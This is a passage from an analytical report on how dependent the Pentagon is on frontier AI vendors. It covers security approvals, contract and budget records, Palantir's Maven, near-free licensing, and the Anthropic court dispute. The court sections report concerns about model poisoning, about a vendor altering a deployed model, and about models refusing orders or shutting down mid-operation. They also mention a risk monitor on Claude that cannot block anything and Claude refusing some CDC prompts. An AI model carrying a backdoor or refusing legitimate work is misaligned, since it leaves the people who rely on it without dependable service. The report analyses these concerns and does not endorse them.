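Faster approval should make agencies less dependent on any one vendor, but how much depends on which approvals get faster. The 30-day rule mainly helps companies whose models are already on classified networks. Their new versions would arrive within a month, while a newcomer would still have to find a sponsor and go through every step, so the incumbent's lead could grow. Reciprocity does more for rivals, but only those that already have an authorization somewhere. If one command has authorized a system that uses OpenAI's models on a secret network, other commands could accept that decision and have a substitute ready much sooner.

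Waivers may also save less time than Hegseth hoped. Much of the work the former official described to Nextgov was engineering, and a board cannot waive the need for computing power. ChatGPT and Grok both missed their target dates after the memo came out, which suggests that paperwork was not the only obstacle. The memo's requirement for modular systems could matter more. Those systems must have interfaces that let an outside company connect its product without the main contractor's help, which would make it harder for an integrator to control which models are added.

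The case for keeping the checks is that they find real problems. If the NSA has less time to test a new environment by attacking it, the Pentagon may get a second vendor sooner but with an undetected vulnerability. Officials would then have to choose between running a flawed system and switching it off, which would be hard for an agency with no other model. Waivers would be safer for a second or third model than for the first one on a network, because staff could go back to the models they already had if something went wrong.

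Approval becomes less informative as it gets easier to obtain. In 2019, DISA announced a blanket authorization that let military users put data at level 2, the lowest level on its scale, on any service with FedRAMP's Moderate rating, without waiting for a separate written decision. After that, an outsider could not infer from level 2 approval whether anyone in the military wanted the service. A similar rule for levels 5 and 6 would immediately produce a long list of approved models. Some would be real substitutes, but many would have no connection to the agency's data and no users. Better evidence would then be when each model appeared in a working system and what share of the work moved to it.

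Accreditation is also one of the few points when an official can attach conditions to a model before anyone relies on it. DISA can put conditions in a provisional authorization, and a command's authorizing official can add restrictions needed for secure operation. These could plausibly include logging or a fixed model version, though probably not a limit on surveillance, which isn't a question of network security. Under automatic reciprocity, a second command would accept the first one's decision as it stands and might never consider adding its own conditions. Its next chance to do so would come when the authorization expires, and by then the command's staff may have used the model every day for years.

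## Contract awards and budget lines

Security approval allows a model on a network, but an agency still has to buy it, and the purchase usually leaves a public record. These records show which agencies and vendors signed contracts more clearly than they show how much an agency relies on what it bought.

### Reading the public record

The amount in a contract headline is usually a ceiling, the most the agency may spend. The obligation, the money the government has legally committed so far, can be far smaller. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. The contracts could be worth $91.8 billion in total, but agencies had obligated only $7.2 billion, or about 8%. The Pentagon accounted for almost 99% of the potential value.

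Even the smaller figure is only a rough guide to AI spending. A keyword search counts the full value of a contract even when AI is a small part of it, and it misses contracts whose descriptions mention only "Maven".

Five kinds of record are useful, and each has gaps:

| Record | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Pentagon notices | Value, money committed at signing, end date, often the degree of competition | Awards under $7.5 million; classified contracts |
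| Award databases, such as USAspending.gov | Changes in money and dates over a contract's life | Classified contracts; much of what a contractor pays its own suppliers; roughly the last 90 days of military awards |
| Sole-source justifications | Why the agency thinks only one supplier will do | Other transaction agreements; most orders under an existing contract |
| Other transaction agreements | Parties, dates and money, through the databases | Usually the text, including any limits on use |
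| Budget exhibits | Past and planned spending by program | Details of classified programs; licenses that offices pay for out of general operating accounts |

The wording of a contract notice can be more informative than the amount. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists a $95 million contract for laser detectors that legally skipped competition on the ground that only one supplier could meet the need. It calls a Lockheed Martin award "a sole source acquisition" without giving a reason. BAE Systems won a $172 million order in "a competitive acquisition" that drew one offer. An agency that receives only one bid may be as dependent on its supplier as one that never held a competition.

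Other transaction agreements need particular care because frontier vendors often sell through them. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes the prototype version as a binding but flexible way to pay for research without all the rules of ordinary contracts. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, and concluded that they prefer contracts they can negotiate, revise and sign quickly. Negotiation can produce unusual terms, such as a limit on surveillance, but outsiders rarely get to read them.

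If a prototype succeeds, an agency that held a competition for it can give the winner the follow-on production contract without holding another. A contract may therefore be labeled "competed" in a database even though the agency won't hold another competition for years. The original competition may also have been minimal. Defense One reports that Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's head, recommends that companies sell through Tradewinds, the Pentagon's online marketplace, where he said a five-minute video "satisfies the competitive requirement".

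Spending by the intelligence agencies is the hardest to track because the government publishes the total intelligence budget but not what the CIA or NSA spends on AI models. Secrecy affects the Pentagon's records too. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* notes that neither Google nor the Pentagon had commented publicly on the details of their latest contract.

### Two million dollars under a $200 million ceiling

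In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents and other prototypes, each with "a $200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025). Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) pointed out that the total would reach $800 million only if the office exercised every option.

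According to the Pentagon's contract notices, the office obligated $1,999,998 to each of the four companies at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. The total was about $8 million.

OpenAI's agreement is the clearest example of how misleading the ceiling was as a measure of spending, because its public record includes a later amendment. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry on a commercial site that republishes federal contract data, was last modified on March 31, 2026, more than nine months after the award. It still listed an obligation of about $2.0 million, one-hundredth of the $200 million ceiling. The amendment had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

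OpenAI was reporting annualized revenue of $10 billion when it won the award, so the $2 million was about 0.02% of a year's sales. Losing this agreement would have made little financial difference to OpenAI, though the company might have worried about the larger contracts it hoped to win later.

The military also spent money on OpenAI outside the CDAO agreement. In October 2025 US Cyber Command signed a one-year agreement with the company for "AI platform training" and committed the full $3.5 million at once, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That was more than the CDAO had committed to its much-publicized prototype, but the award was still too small for the daily notices. The agreement was due to end on October 15, 2026. If Cyber Command renewed it then, the renewal may not appear until January 2027 because military reporting is delayed.

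| Award | Ceiling or price | Committed | Ends | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CDAO prototype | $200 million | $2.0 million by March 2026 | June 2027 | Competed |
| Anthropic and Google, CDAO prototypes | $200 million each | $2.0 million each at signing | July 2027 | Competed |
| AIQ Phase (xAI), CDAO prototype | $200 million | $2.0 million at signing | July 2026, by the original notice | Competed |
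| OpenAI, Cyber Command training | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | October 2026 | Competed |
| Palantir, Maven | $480 million, later nearly $1.3 billion | Depends on orders | 2029 | Orders need no new competition |
| Palantir, Army enterprise agreement | $10 billion | Depends on orders | About 2035 | Orders need no new competition |
| Google, government-wide Gemini offer | $0.47 per agency | Close to nothing | End of 2026 | Open to any agency |

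Contract records can list a vendor under an unfamiliar name or give conflicting dates. The July 2025 notice lists AIQ Phase LLC where the CDAO's announcement of the same day lists xAI, so AIQ Phase is evidently xAI. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* also files the agreement under AIQ, so a search for "xAI" could miss it. The notice gave an estimated completion date of July 2026 for Anthropic's and Google's work, but HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590013* put the end of both agreements in July 2027. Anthropic also described its agreement as lasting two years.

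### Where Claude disappears from the records

The CDAO's agreement with Anthropic came eight months after Claude had become available on secret networks through Palantir. In early 2025, searching the award data for Anthropic's name was therefore unlikely to reveal that Claude was there. Someone who ran the same search a year later would have found a $2 million prototype and might reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was a minor supplier, even though it supplied Maven's only language model.

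Contract records are misleading because the Pentagon bought Maven from Palantir with Claude included, so the public contract was with Palantir. Contractors must report some subcontracts, but a general software license used to serve many customers may not count as one. The amount Palantir paid for Claude is private.

Contract awards may not show which frontier models an agency uses, because staff can reach the models through other products. The CDAO's 2025 announcement lists several such routes to language models, including Maven, the data platform Advana, and an Army service that runs on software from the company Ask Sage. An award for any of these could cover the use of a frontier model without naming it. An outsider trying to find out which vendor an office depends on would therefore learn more from the list of models in the product than from total payments to the vendor.

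### Palantir's contracts for Maven

The public figures for Palantir are much larger. In May 2024 the company won a five-year Maven contract worth up to $480 million. DefenseScoop reports that a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, saying it expected more demand. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract*, a Military.com article, puts the increase at up to $795 million, which fits the new total. It also mentions an expansion of roughly $100 million in late 2024.

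It's unclear how much of this was for the Maven Smart System, because Project Maven includes other work. CSIS reports that the Pentagon added work on that system to the larger contract only in the fall of 2025. In any case, a higher ceiling is a forecast of purchases. The Pentagon might expect to buy more because it depends on the product, or because the product is popular, even if it could be replaced.

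The Army's separate enterprise agreement with Palantir probably matters more. The Army signed it in 2025 to consolidate its data systems and software, and it is worth up to $10 billion over a decade. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to move all Maven contracts to this agreement. The Army can then add Maven users by placing another order, usually without a new competition or a public justification. Rivals that might have expected to bid for Maven in 2029 may not get a real chance until about 2035.

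Smaller awards extend Palantir's reach into other work. In September 2026 the Army gave the company $48.1 million to modernize ammunition management (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). According to Terrill, the Marine Corps' new Maven license covers every network its staff may use, whereas the old one covered selected commands and only the secret network. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit, so the Corps bought access for far more people than were using the system. The number of people a license covers is therefore an even weaker sign of dependence than the number of users.

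Allies' contracts are also large compared with the CDAO's prototype agreements. Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, puts Poland's Maven contract at $300 million, more than 35 times what the CDAO initially committed to all four frontier vendors combined.

The clearest recent sign that the Pentagon favors Palantir is a one-page memo from August 4, 2026, titled "Funding Palantir". In it, Feinberg told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027, or about $31 million a month, and to look for ways to continue the funding until the end of 2028. The memo credits Palantir with helping the department understand delays in making munitions, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*. Feinberg didn't specify which products the money would buy or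 which accounts it would come from. A Pentagon official called the memo standard practice and said that other companies receive similar treatment, but declined to name any.

In *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, Wakeman (2026) notes that the memo doesn't mention the justifications that sole-source work requires. Such justifications may never appear if officials spend the money through orders under the Army's agreement. Feinberg praised Palantir's work, but in the passages Vincent quotes he didn't claim that no other company could do it. The memo is therefore better evidence of a preference than of dependence. It could still lead to dependence if munitions planners spend the next two years building their work around Palantir's software.

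### Prices close to zero

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, arranged for agencies to get frontier models almost free. It announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025) and that Google would offer Gemini for Government for $0.47 per agency through 2026 (GSA, 2025).

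GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Gemini for Government (Google Cloud, 2025), which is also the name of the product Google offers federal agencies for 47 cents each. The Pentagon may pay more, since it needs a more secure environment and a great deal of computing power. But if the license itself is nearly free, the most widely used AI product in the US military could barely show up in spending data.

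Federal rules don't require competition for very small purchases, so an agency can adopt a 47-cent product without comparing it with rivals. At that price, nobody has to defend a budget line for it either. This can lead to the "bargain-then-ripoff" pattern that Farrell and Klemperer described. By the time the 47-cent offer ends and the vendor proposes a full price, staff have built tools, such as the agents on GenAI.mil, that work only with its product.

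Suppose, hypothetically, that Google charged $10 a month for each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million reported users, or $204 million a year, and an equally good rival charged $9. Switching would save the Pentagon about $20 million a year. If rebuilding the agents and retraining staff cost $40 million, the Pentagon would need about two years to recoup it. Google could keep its higher price for at least that long without giving the Pentagon much reason to leave.

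GenAI.mil's users can now choose ChatGPT or Grok instead of Google's model, which should limit Google's leverage. A low price doesn't always secure a vendor's position either. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude less than seven months after GSA announced that they could get it for $1.

The first price after a discount ends is better evidence of dependence than the discount itself. If an agency pays much more and keeps all its users even though approved rivals charge less, it probably finds it hard to switch. If the price stays near zero, the vendor either lacks the power to raise it or has some other reason to keep the government as a customer. The Gemini offer expires at the end of December 2026, so evidence could appear soon if someone publishes the new price.

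### Maven as a program of record

Feinberg's memo of March 9, 2026, gave officials until the end of the fiscal year on September 30 to make Maven a program of record. A program of record has its own line in the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's multiyear spending plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes Feinberg as writing that this status would provide "stable funding and resourcing".

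A line in the budget plan makes Maven harder to drop quietly. Commands can plan around Maven several years ahead, and an official who wants to drop it has to remove it from a budget that other officials are defending. The line doesn't guarantee money, because Congress still decides each year's budget and the Pentagon sometimes cancels established programs.

The change also gives officials a chance to set terms. Feinberg promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability, so officials have to write requirements that an experimental program might have avoided. But one of the memo's nearly two dozen instructions transferred the decision on whether Maven is secure enough to run from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Michael's research and engineering directorate. The directorate was helping to lead the transition and was under orders to finish by September 30,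 which gave it a motive to be lenient.

It is uncertain whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memo allowed the directorate to adjust the timetable if a task would disrupt Maven's users. DefenseScoop reported that a new program director was appointed in August, which suggests that the transition was under way. Prior (2026), in *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ*, an investor-oriented article from October 8, states that the Pentagon has made the designation. But Prior doesn't cite an official or a document and may have relied on the March plan, so the article can't settle the matter without official confirmation.

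Older reports can add to the confusion because the Pentagon had already made Maven's image-analysis work a program of record in 2023, under the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The next budget request would confirm the 2026 change if it listed the Maven Smart System by name, with amounts for several future years and the CDAO as the responsible office.

### The fiscal 2027 request

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2026. The Next Web compares this with $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy the year before, which would be a fourfold increase. But the earlier figure covers a whole category of spending rather than a single organization, so the true growth could be quite different.

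Little of the $54.6 billion is likely to reach the companies that make language models. The organization's name suggests that it will mostly buy drones and other autonomous weapons, along with the software that guides them. A language model might help plan their missions, but much of the money would presumably pay for hardware.

The requests for Maven are more relevant. Vincent reports one for more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to it, and another for $60 million to fund a little-known virtual operations center. CSIS puts the request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another battle management system, at $2.3 billion. That figure probably includes the $1.5 billion, so adding the two would count it twice.

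The request for wider access exceeds Maven's contract ceiling for 2024 to 2029, which may be one reason for moving the program to the Army's $10 billion agreement. It equals about $15,000 for each of Maven's roughly 100,000 users, though the money is meant to add more users. Most of it would go to Palantir and to the cost of running the system. If a tenth paid for language models, the frontier vendors would share $150 million, less than 0.3% of the amount requested for autonomous warfare. The budget request doesn't list spending on language models separately, so the share could be higher or lower.

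It is also unclear how much of these requests Congress has approved. Congress can cut or raise each line, and the tables that accompany the yearly spending law show the changes. If Congress only temporarily extends the previous year's budget, agencies generally can't start new programs, which could delay Maven's expansion even if nobody in Congress opposes it. Lawmakers have held Maven up before, according to an official cited in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022).

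The spending law is one of Congress's better opportunities to set terms on military AI. Lawmakers could, for example, withhold part of Maven's money until the Pentagon reports which language models it uses and how long each would take to replace. This condition would apply no matter which company supplied the model, and would produce figures that contract records lack.

### Which contract facts matter most

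A sole-source justification can be close to a written admission that an agency depends on its vendor. Federal rules let agencies treat the original supplier of some specialized work as the only possible one if switching would duplicate costs that competition wouldn't recover, or would cause unacceptable delays. Those are roughly the switching cost and the migration time in the bargaining model. A justification should also describe the agency's search for other suppliers and any steps it will take to make competition possible next time. If the agency promises the same steps in three justifications in a row, it probably isn't getting any less dependent.

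Officials write these documents to win permission to skip competition, so they have a reason to exaggerate how hard a supplier is to replace. The details are more trustworthy than the conclusion, because a rival or an auditor can check a statement such as "moving 40 data feeds would take 14 months." The absence of competition is not strong evidence of dependence by itself. Denford and colleagues think uncompeted AI contracts probably reflect a belief that only one firm can do the work, but agencies also skip competition because of urgency or to support small businesses.

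A bridge extension is a short, paid continuation of a contract that was about to end, usually because the replacement isn't ready. It shows that the agency couldn't or wouldn't stop on the planned date. One extension may only mean that the paperwork was late, but several in a row suggest that the agency is struggling to leave. The amount of money matters too. OpenAI's CDAO agreement was extended by a year for one additional dollar, which is evidence of unfinished work at most.

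Data and exit rights determine what an agency would still have after a split with its vendor. Accounts conflict over who owns Maven. Terrill calls it a platform "owned by the government", while Stanley, in his March demonstration, called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". Both could be partly right if the government owns the data and Palantir owns the software. In that case the Pentagon could leave with its target lists and maps but would have to rebuild the connections and workflows that make them useful. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) calls the Pentagon's strategies for acquiring intellectual-property rights in AI systems "conflicted". The contract clauses to look for are those that let the agency export its data in a usable format, keep the tools its staff have built, and continue receiving service while it moves.

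Exit rights are easiest to get before signing, and few people outside the agency see these clauses. Stanley told a conference that "90%" of the language in the Pentagon's contracts and other transaction agreements is standard, and that AI could often make the simple updates. Automation could help if the standard text includes good exit rights. Otherwise, officials will have to remember to add them each time, while giving the rest of the contract less and less attention.

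Recompetition dates show when an agency could next change suppliers or demand new terms. The Gemini offer expires in December 2026, the first funding period in the Palantir memo ends in March 2027, and OpenAI's and Google's prototype agreements end in June and July 2027. The original Maven contract runs until 2029.

The decisions behind a renewal come much earlier than these dates. Stanley said the Pentagon can now choose a vendor within days, but getting from a first call for proposals to permission to run on its networks "could be 18 months". At that pace, a newcomer hoping to replace OpenAI in June 2027 would have had to start in December 2025, so the only realistic competitors for that renewal are companies whose models the Pentagon has already approved. For Maven's 2029 date, a rival would need to start by late 2027, and would take a considerable risk if the Army could keep ordering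 from Palantir until 2035.

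## Court records from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Contract talks between the Pentagon and its AI vendors normally stay private, but after Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts on March 9, 2026, the government had to file the emails and memos behind its decision to exclude the company. These records give the most detailed public account of what a frontier vendor can and can't do to a military customer.

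### From GenAI.mil to the ultimatum

The dispute began over adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform, which the two sides started discussing in the fall of 2025. The Pentagon told Anthropic it had to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's rules for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions but kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

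Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a compromise harder by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Six days later, Amodei wrote to Michael that the two limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations.

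Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

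More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies already using it. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday, March 3. On Wednesday morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

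### Each side's case

Michael argued that a vendor that limits lawful military uses is claiming a veto over operations. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a fight, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He thought the risk grew when Anthropic took its case to the press. He later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit.

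Commanders have good reason not to want to consult a software company during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, made a similar argument after the California ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He objected to a "mission-critical" vendor keeping control over lawful military uses. His argument assumes a good deal of dependence, because it works only if the vendor is critical to the mission.

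In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic argued that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance and couldn't vouch for it in either use. It said that the Pentagon had previously accepted the same limits on these uses, and that Anthropic had offered to help it move to another vendor. The company also argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

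Anthropic also said Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. Both Anthropic and Michael had a reason to make Claude sound important, since Anthropic wanted to show that the Pentagon had trusted it and Michael wanted to show how much damage the company could do.

### What Anthropic could control after delivery

Judge Rita Lin ruled on the California case on August 27 without a trial, which a judge may do when the two sides don't disagree about the facts that matter. She treated the following points as undisputed:

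| Question | Answer for Claude on the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|
| Can Anthropic enforce its two limits? | Only through the contract; it has no technical means |
| Can it see what users ask? | No |
| Can it shut the model down or alter it? | No |
| Does the model change by itself? | No; it stays as it was on delivery |
| How does the Pentagon get a newer version? | Anthropic trains a new model, which replaces the old one |
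| Who decides whether to install it? | The Pentagon, after it and the cloud companies have tested it |

The Pentagon's version of Claude includes a monitor that scores how risky each prompt is, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

The government dropped its most alarming claim as the case went on. On March 17, Michael declared to the court that Anthropic would be reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that the Pentagon's true concern was that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly "poisoned", not that it could access a running model.

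The Pentagon therefore needed Anthropic's permission under the contract, but could have acted without it. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the department would have broken the contract, but Anthropic would have had no direct way of finding out. For every other task, the Pentagon could keep running the version it had. It relied on the company for new models and for help when a model didn't do what its users needed.

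The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needed that kind of help in 2025. It was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the files suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result. If Anthropic and the government had been in a legal fight at the time, the agency might have had to accept the refusals or find another model.

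An agency that can keep its old model running is in a much better bargaining position. In the earlier example, the agency got only 40 a month while it migrated, so it lost 540 over two years by leaving. If it can keep using the old model, worth 100 a month, until the substitute is ready, it gets six months at 100 and eighteen at 90. That totals 2,220, compared with 2,400 for staying. The agency then loses 180 by leaving, less than the 200 the vendor would lose, so the vendor rather than the agency has to concede. The agency's real loss would be larger, because staff would have to learn the new system while doing their normal work, and an agency that stayed would also have received better models over those two years.

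This protection depends on where the model runs. A vendor has much more control over a model that customers use through its own service. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene in real time. The same kind of control let Anthropic disable its two most advanced models for everyone in June 2026. An outsider judging an agency's dependence should therefore find out early whether the agency holds a copy of the model or sends its questions to the vendor.

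### The threat to force a sale

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other work. Using it on Anthropic would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was a likely saboteur.

The threat is also a sign of dependence. A buyer with a good substitute has little reason to force a reluctant company to sell. Hegseth made the threat four days before the war with Iran began, when losing a model that planners were already using would have been especially awkward.

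The threat to use the Act could also have been a bargaining tactic. It was easy to make, and it would have made refusal look pointless, since Anthropic might have ended up supplying Claude on the Pentagon's terms anyway. Hegseth threatened to ban the company in the same meeting, and he can't have intended to do both. He also said he had other vendors. When the deadline came, he chose the ban, which suggests either that he thought the Pentagon could manage without Claude or that his lawyers doubted the Act could force a company to drop its terms.

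The government's later actions are better evidence because they carried a risk. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would go on serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump wrote "We don't need it", but in the same post he threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help during the phase-out. If officials believed that Anthropic might sabotage its software, keeping Claude on military networks during a war was dangerous. They either didn't believe it or thought that removing Claude at once would be worse. The California evidence supports the first explanation, but both could be true, and officials would hardly have needed six months to remove a tool they didn't depend on. Some of that time may just reflect how slowly the Pentagon changes any software.

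The government also kept pursuing Anthropic's newer models. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. According to news reports that Anthropic filed in court, the NSA and NASA began using Mythos at about that time. We would expect this if agencies depend on a vendor mainly for its next model. An older copy of Claude would not have helped an agency that wanted what Mythos could do.

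### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts. Lin heard the challenge to the first, and the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge to the second.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026, by one judge | September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
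| Law | A section of the 2011 defense authorization act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The designation is unlawful | The exclusion stands |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation didn't fit the 2011 provision, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read that as covering hidden attacks, not open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth had also skipped some required steps. He never told Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although the Pentagon's rules required one from its intelligence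 chief.

Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she didn't make the Pentagon buy anything from Anthropic.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law at issue covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems posed the kind of risk the law covers. In a passage that Reuters quotes, he took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. He held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the full docket.

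In April, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company said it has no visibility into a deployed model and no "kill switch". At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These worries don't necessarily contradict the finding that Anthropic can't shut Claude down, because the judges may have been thinking of a model that stops because of how its maker trained it. A model that refuses an order at a bad moment does the same damage whether or not anyone at Anthropic caused the refusal deliberately.

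If that was the worry, it applies to every vendor. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other black-box model. ChatGPT and Grok, which replaced Claude in Maven, could also refuse a request or fail without warning. Changing vendors doesn't remove this risk, but the Pentagon can reduce it by testing each version and keeping a second model ready.

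Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Her dissent was based on the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but it is almost certainly missing the word "not", because that argument would have been a reason to join the majority.

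Others have criticized the majority on similar grounds. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

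The ruling affects bargaining even if it reveals nothing about how much the Pentagon needed Claude. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Fearing similar losses, other vendors may accept the Pentagon's terms without a dispute even when the Pentagon has no substitute for their models. An outsider might then wrongly conclude that it had plenty of alternatives.

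On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary order from March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

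### How much weight to give court records

The most useful evidence in the court files is the emails and memos that officials wrote before anyone sued. For example, Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal hurt the government's case, and he had no reason to write it unless he meant it. Sworn declarations come next, since a witness who lies in one risks prosecution. Complaints and briefs are lawyers' arguments. When trade associations told the court that the ban had thrown their members' work "into disarray", they were describing real switching costs but also trying to get the ban lifted.

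Most of what the court accepted about how Claude works comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business. The government filed nothing to contradict him. He is probably right, because the government runs the systems in question and had a strong motive to prove him wrong. But it may also have left some points unchallenged because it had changed its argument, or because the evidence against them was secret.

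Each side's disclosures also depended on what it had to prove. Anthropic needed to show that it couldn't interfere with Claude, so it stressed how little power it has over a customer after delivery. It would presumably tell investors more about how hard its products are to replace. The Pentagon had to show that Anthropic was dangerous. Neither court had to decide how long replacing Claude would take or how much work would suffer in the meantime.

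Lawsuits are also a biased sample of relationships between agencies and vendors. An agency that can't do without a vendor will probably give in before anyone goes to court, and a vendor that accepts every condition has nothing to sue about. The Pentagon's willingness to break with Anthropic suggests that its leaders expected to manage without the company.

The records also became public late. Amodei and Michael were arguing over terms by early December 2025, but their emails came out only after Anthropic sued in March, when the Pentagon had already ordered Claude's removal. Outsiders could still use them to prepare for the next contract, for instance by asking whether other vendors' models also run where the vendor can't access them.

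According to the court files, the Department of Health and Human Services told its employees on March 2, three days after Trump's order, to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" to Claude. Officials there evidently didn't have a list of these when they needed one. Congress could require the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to draw up such a list every year for each model they use, while they are still on good terms with the vendor. These lists could give better evidence of dependence than the court files do.

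## Replacing Claude: a direct test of dependence

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The order created something close to a natural experiment. Many agencies had to give up the same supplier at the same time, and some had built far more of their work around it than others, so outsiders can compare how they responded.

### Days for civilian agencies, months for the Pentagon

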